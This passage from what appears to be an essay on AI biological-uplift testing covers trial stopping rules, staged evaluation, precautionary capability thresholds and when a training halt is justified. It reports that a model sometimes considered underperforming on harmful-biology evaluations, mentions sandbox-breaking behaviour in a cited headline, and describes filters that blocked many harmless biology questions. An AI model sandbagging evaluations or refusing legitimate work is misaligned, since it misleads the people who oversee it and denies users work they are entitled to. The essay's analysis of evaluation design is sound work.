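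Trial designers fix the timing of these interim looks in advance, because repeated looks make a false alarm more likely. If a drug does nothing, one test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With five evenly spaced looks at that level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Designers therefore usually require much stronger evidence at the early looks.

In an uplift trial, the board would have to treat participants' success as the harm, because volunteers could learn dangerous skills without being injured. Its members would need to be independent of the developer and able to judge participants' work as it came in. A developer might welcome an early stop if it left too little data to trigger a halt, so the rules should specify beforehand what an early stop means for training.

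### A worked stopping rule

Suppose researchers plan to give a model to 75 people, starting with a group of 20, and will stop if at least 4 of those 20 complete the task. If each person independently has the same chance of success, p, the chance of stopping is:

1 − [(1 − p)²⁰ + 20p(1 − p)¹⁹ + 190p²(1 − p)¹⁸ + 1,140p³(1 − p)¹⁷]

The four terms in the square brackets are the chances of zero, one, two and three successes. The table applies the formula to four invented success rates.

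| True success rate | Chance that the trial stops | Average number of people given the model | Average success rate seen when the trial stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6% | 74 | 21% |
| 10% | 13% | 68 | 22% |
| 20% | 59% | 43 | 26% |
| 30% | 89% | 26 | 32% |

The rule rarely interrupts a trial of a weak model. With a true rate of 30%, it cuts the average number of people who receive the model's help from 75 to 26, which lowers the participant hazard by about 65%. That would offset a nearly threefold rise in hazard, but not the 22-fold rise in the earlier example.

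Stopping at 2 successes instead of 4 would catch 99% of models with a 30% success rate, but would also stop 26% of trials in which the true rate was 5%. The right number depends on how dangerous the task is and how much would be lost by interrupting a trial.

How often the rule stops a trial also depends on how well the control arm does. If 20% of people could do the task with only the internet, the rule would stop 59% of trials even when the model gave no help. More than half of the control arm succeeded at Active Site's cell-growing task, so the rule would almost certainly have stopped that trial. A better rule would also require the treated arm to lead the control arm by a set number of successes.

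The rule can protect the other 55 people only if the first 20 finish, and graders mark their work, before anyone else starts. Active Site's participants all worked during the same eight weeks, and running two such groups in sequence would have taken at least 16 weeks. The board could save time by stopping the trial when participants reached an intermediate step, before they had learned the whole task, but progress on intermediate steps doesn't always lead to finished work.

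### What an early stop costs

Trials that stop early tend to overstate effects, because a lucky run of successes can trigger the stop. In the table, when the true rate is 10%, the trials that stop early show an average rate of 22%. A regulator relying on that figure could conclude that a model with a true rate of 10% had passed a 20% threshold.

The stopped trial also gives a very imprecise comparison. If 4 of 20 treated participants and 1 of 20 controls succeed, the risk ratio is 4, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 33 by the usual approximation, even before correcting for the early stop. The early stop would give a regulator a reason for caution but not a reliable estimate of how much the model helps, so the regulator would still have to decide under uncertainty.

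Doctors can usually withdraw a drug when a trial stops early, but participants in an uplift trial keep the skills they have gained. If the true completion rate is 30%, an average of six people in the first group will have completed the task by the time the board meets. Stopping early also does little about the trial's records, which accounted for nearly all of the hazard in the earlier example.

### Testing in stages

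Researchers can avoid more of the hazard by never starting the most dangerous work. Staged testing would begin with tests of the model without human participants. If the results left real doubt about whether the model had reached the threshold, vetted experts would write plans with its help. Participants would attempt laboratory work, on a harmless proxy, only if the plans also left real doubt.

Suppose ten models need testing. If model-only tests settle six cases and expert planning settles two more, only two models need a laboratory trial. With 75 treated participants per trial, 150 people would receive a model's help in the laboratory instead of 750.

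Every stage that can clear a model is another chance to miss that it has crossed the threshold. If each of three stages catches 90% of models above the threshold, and their errors are independent, such a model has only a 73% chance of being caught by all three. The early stages should therefore clear only models that are far below the threshold, and pass close cases on. They should also produce results that can justify a halt, or researchers would have to run the most hazardous stage on every model that looked dangerous.

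### High test scores and weak laboratory results

Model-only tests are quick and expose no participants to dangerous help. Hindustan Times describes a test of 322 virology troubleshooting questions on which recent models score 55% to 61%, against 22% for leading experts. But novices in the Active Site trial, who used the best models of mid-2025, completed no more laboratory work than the control group.

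A high score therefore shows that a model has useful knowledge, but not that novices can tell its good advice from its bad.

A low score would be more informative if researchers could be sure it reflected the model's full ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 gives two reasons for doubt. Even a version trained without the usual safeguards sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on harmful biology tasks, although Anthropic thinks this did not change its conclusions. Mythos 5 also scored 0.77 on one long virology task, while its predecessor, Mythos Preview, scored 0.81. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps for which the grading guide gave credit.

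Anthropic considers 0.80 a notable score on this task. A rule that cleared every model below that score would have cleared Mythos 5 and flagged Mythos Preview, although Anthropic judges Mythos 5 the more capable model. On a second task of the same kind, Mythos 5 scored 0.91. Using several tests makes such a mistake less likely, but whoever writes the halt rule must then decide how many a model has to fail.

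A written planning exercise adds human participants and can show whether experts write better plans with the model. Anthropic tried a harmless version with Mythos 5. It paired each of six biologists with an expert in using LLMs and gave the pairs 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three had more general training.

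Two of the three generalist pairs outperformed all three specialist pairs. Anthropic calls this the strongest sign from any single test that the model might replace scarce expertise. But if the six pairs had finished in random order, generalists would have taken the top two places 20% of the time. Every pair had access to the model, so the exercise can't show how much the model helped. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but there was no control group to check that estimate against.

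The exercise is still a promising substitute, because it tested advanced biological planning without asking anyone to plan an attack. Anything stolen from it would have been advice on protecting crops. Like any proxy, though, it may not predict performance on the dangerous task well.

Expert planning is weak evidence of what novices can do, and nobody is allowed to test whether a dangerous plan works. In 2025 a Microsoft team designed 76,000 altered versions of dangerous DNA sequences to test the screening of DNA orders, according to Hindustan Times. The team was warned that others might interpret making the sequences to see if they worked as developing biological weapons, and it didn't make any.

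Proxy laboratory work tests manual skill, but its results arrive late. Hindustan Times reports that four leading models with better biological abilities appeared in the six months it took Active Site to publish. Developers who continue training during a laboratory trial will get results for a model they have already surpassed, while requiring them to wait turns the trial into a temporary halt.

### Precautionary findings in practice

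AI companies already act without waiting for proof that a model is dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, including filters for weapons-related requests and answers. Anthropic called this a precaution because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons.

The decision followed a written-plan trial, for which Gupta and colleagues list uplift ratios of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 at the same time without the stricter safeguards. The ratio of 1.82 given earlier for Opus 4 came from a different trial, on laboratory protocols. The written-plan trial was a reason for concern about Opus 4, but it was weak evidence that Sonnet 4 was safer, because each condition had only 8 to 10 people and chance could account for much of the difference between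 the models.

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when it gave its "High" designation for biology to ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer. Google also strengthened its precautions that year. According to Hindustan Times, all three companies could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons.

By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new type.

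Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, without claiming to have proved it. Anthropic says the model was generally stronger than earlier ones for which the company had not ruled out CB-1, so the company would apply the classification unless it found compelling evidence against it.

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was near the CB-2 threshold but had not crossed it. It found the model weak at producing original ideas and poor at noticing when a plan was going wrong. But it also thought Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups if deployed without safeguards, and might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. The CB-1 standard treats a model as dangerous unless the evidence rules it out. If Anthropic had applied that standard to CB-2, it might well have treated CB-2 as crossed too.

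In September 2026, Anthropic again found that CB-1 applied and CB-2 did not, this time for a newer release, Mythos 5.1. In November it reached the same judgement on CB-2 for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, so the findings from before and after August may not be exactly comparable.

The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the November decision but asks what result would have changed it. In one biology exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. Their estimate for work done with Opus 5.5, another recent model, was 8.4 days. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Without a threshold fixed in advance, readers could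 disagree about whether these results suggest the model crossed it.

### From safeguards to a training halt

A finding that researchers "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold is a good basis for safeguards, partly because companies can adjust them. When Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, its filters sent many harmless biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic says it prioritized broad coverage over precision to launch sooner.

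Two months later, Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The number fell by about another 40% from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to the full model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

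A training halt is harder to adjust because developers can't exempt harmless uses of a model that doesn't exist yet. A long halt could delay new medicines and leave expensive computers idle. It could also let any developers who refused to join get ahead.

In the earlier calculation, a needless halt did 1 unit of harm and a missed crossing did 9. If safeguards do 0.02 units of harm by blocking legitimate work and prevent 90% of the harm from a missed crossing, they are worth having when the chance of a crossing is above about 0.25%. Without safeguards, a halt is worthwhile only if that chance is above 10%.

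Once the safeguards are in place, a missed crossing does only 0.9 units of harm, so the chance of a crossing would have to exceed about 53% to justify a halt. If the safeguards prevented only half the harm, that chance would only have to exceed about 18%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the same weak evidence can justify safeguards but not a halt, and how heavily the case for a halt depends on how well the safeguards work.

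Filters on a public model don't protect against theft of the model. Anthropic thinks a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, though it does not believe such states are currently prioritising this. A training halt wouldn't remove that danger, because Mythos 5 already exists, but it would prevent developers from creating a more capable model that could be stolen. So the harm to weigh against the drawbacks of a halt is mainly what later models would add.

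A halt based on a "cannot rule out" finding also has no obvious end. Anthropic can apply CB-1 to each new model by default because doing so triggers safeguards that it already operates. If a halt rule had the same default, the first model that nobody could clear would block all later ones. Small trials would make this likely, because they may be unable to clear even a model that gives no help. A developer that wanted to resume training would then have a strong reason to demand a larger trial, which would bring back the hazards that the precautionary finding was supposed to avoid.

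A short halt is easier to justify. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that in late 2026 Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay precautionary and said no incident or specific concern had caused it. Anthropic planned to use the time to improve security and its standards for model behaviour, and might extend the delay if progress was too slow. The decision was voluntary and had no reported connection to a weapons threshold, but it shows that a leading company can pause training without proof of danger.

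A halt agreement could use a precautionary finding in the same way, to start a pause of a few months with a fixed review date. During the pause, the developer could improve its safeguards and an independent body could run the safer tests. Extending the pause would require stronger evidence, or a failure to fix a named problem. The developer would then have a way to resume training without giving dozens of people dangerous help.

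The agreement could also let a regulator act on forecasts. Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research applies when the company observes or expects a set degree of acceleration. thezvi reports that the day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic announced it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A weapons threshold with the same wording would let a regulator act before anyone built the dangerous model. But a forecast is easier to dispute than a trial result, and a developer would have a strong reason to predict slow progress if a forecast of fast progress would stop its training.

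### Criteria fixed in advance

The threshold exceedance framework that Gupta and colleagues published in July 2026 would remove some of this discretion by specifying who may take part, what kind of attack the plans must cover, and what results count as crossing the threshold. In most of its attack scenarios, the attacker aims to cause at least 100 casualties.

Besides material uplift, the framework's tests include whether experts rate at least 10% of the sampled instruction as expert-level and whether more than 70% of the plans involved technical instruction from the model. The model met both thresholds in all four weapons domains, so these tests did little to distinguish the dangerous domains from the others.

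The framework also requires the plans to have a high enough chance of success, a level Gupta and colleagues set using databases of past cases. The table shows the test for whether an attacker would manage to deliver the weapon.

| Domain | Past plots counted | Plots in which attackers used the weapon (threshold) | Experts' average estimate for the trial's plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 | 55% | 11% |
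| Biological | 89 | 26% | 7% |
| Radiological | 42 | 7% | 23% |

This sets the highest threshold where past attackers most often managed to use their weapons. A chemical plan would need a 55% chance of delivery to count, while a radiological plan would need only 7%. For mass casualties, the thresholds are 4% for biological plans and 2% for radiological ones. The biological plans, estimated at 7% for delivery and 2.6% for mass casualties, would have met both radiological thresholds. A halt rule should instead set thresholds by how much harm an attack could do, which would probably lower them for biological weapons.

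The framework also uses the lower of two expert panels' averages. For the biological plans, the lower figures came from the scientists. Experts in terrorism and security estimated a 25% chance of delivery and a 19.6% chance of mass casualties. Using the lower estimate reduces false alarms, but a regulator who thought missing a threshold crossing was worse than a false alarm might use the higher one, or at least investigate why the panels disagreed.

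Material uplift is also hard to establish, because the model must improve both new plans and revised ones. If a trial had an 80% chance of detecting each kind of improvement, and the errors were independent, it would have only a 64% chance of detecting both. In the chemical domain, the model helped people improve the practical side of existing plans but not the science, so it did not meet the standard, even though an attacker might need only one kind of help.

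The framework doesn't replace a hazardous trial. Its participants received a completed sample plan showing how much detail to include, then spent six hours writing attack plans. One group spent another four hours revising its plans with the model. Gupta and colleagues describe no rule for stopping early. Their criteria would fit best in the planning stage of a multi-stage scheme, with vetted experts, a harmless sample plan and a monitoring board.

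A halt agreement would also need to limit repeat tests. Amazon retested its model after changing its training and filters, which is reasonable for a decision about release. But if a developer could keep testing an unchanged model until it passed, and each trial had a 10% chance of wrongly clearing it, the model would have a 27% chance of passing at least one of three trials. Each trial would also expose a new group of participants to the model's help. The agreement should require a real change to the model before a retest, and count earlier results along with new ones.
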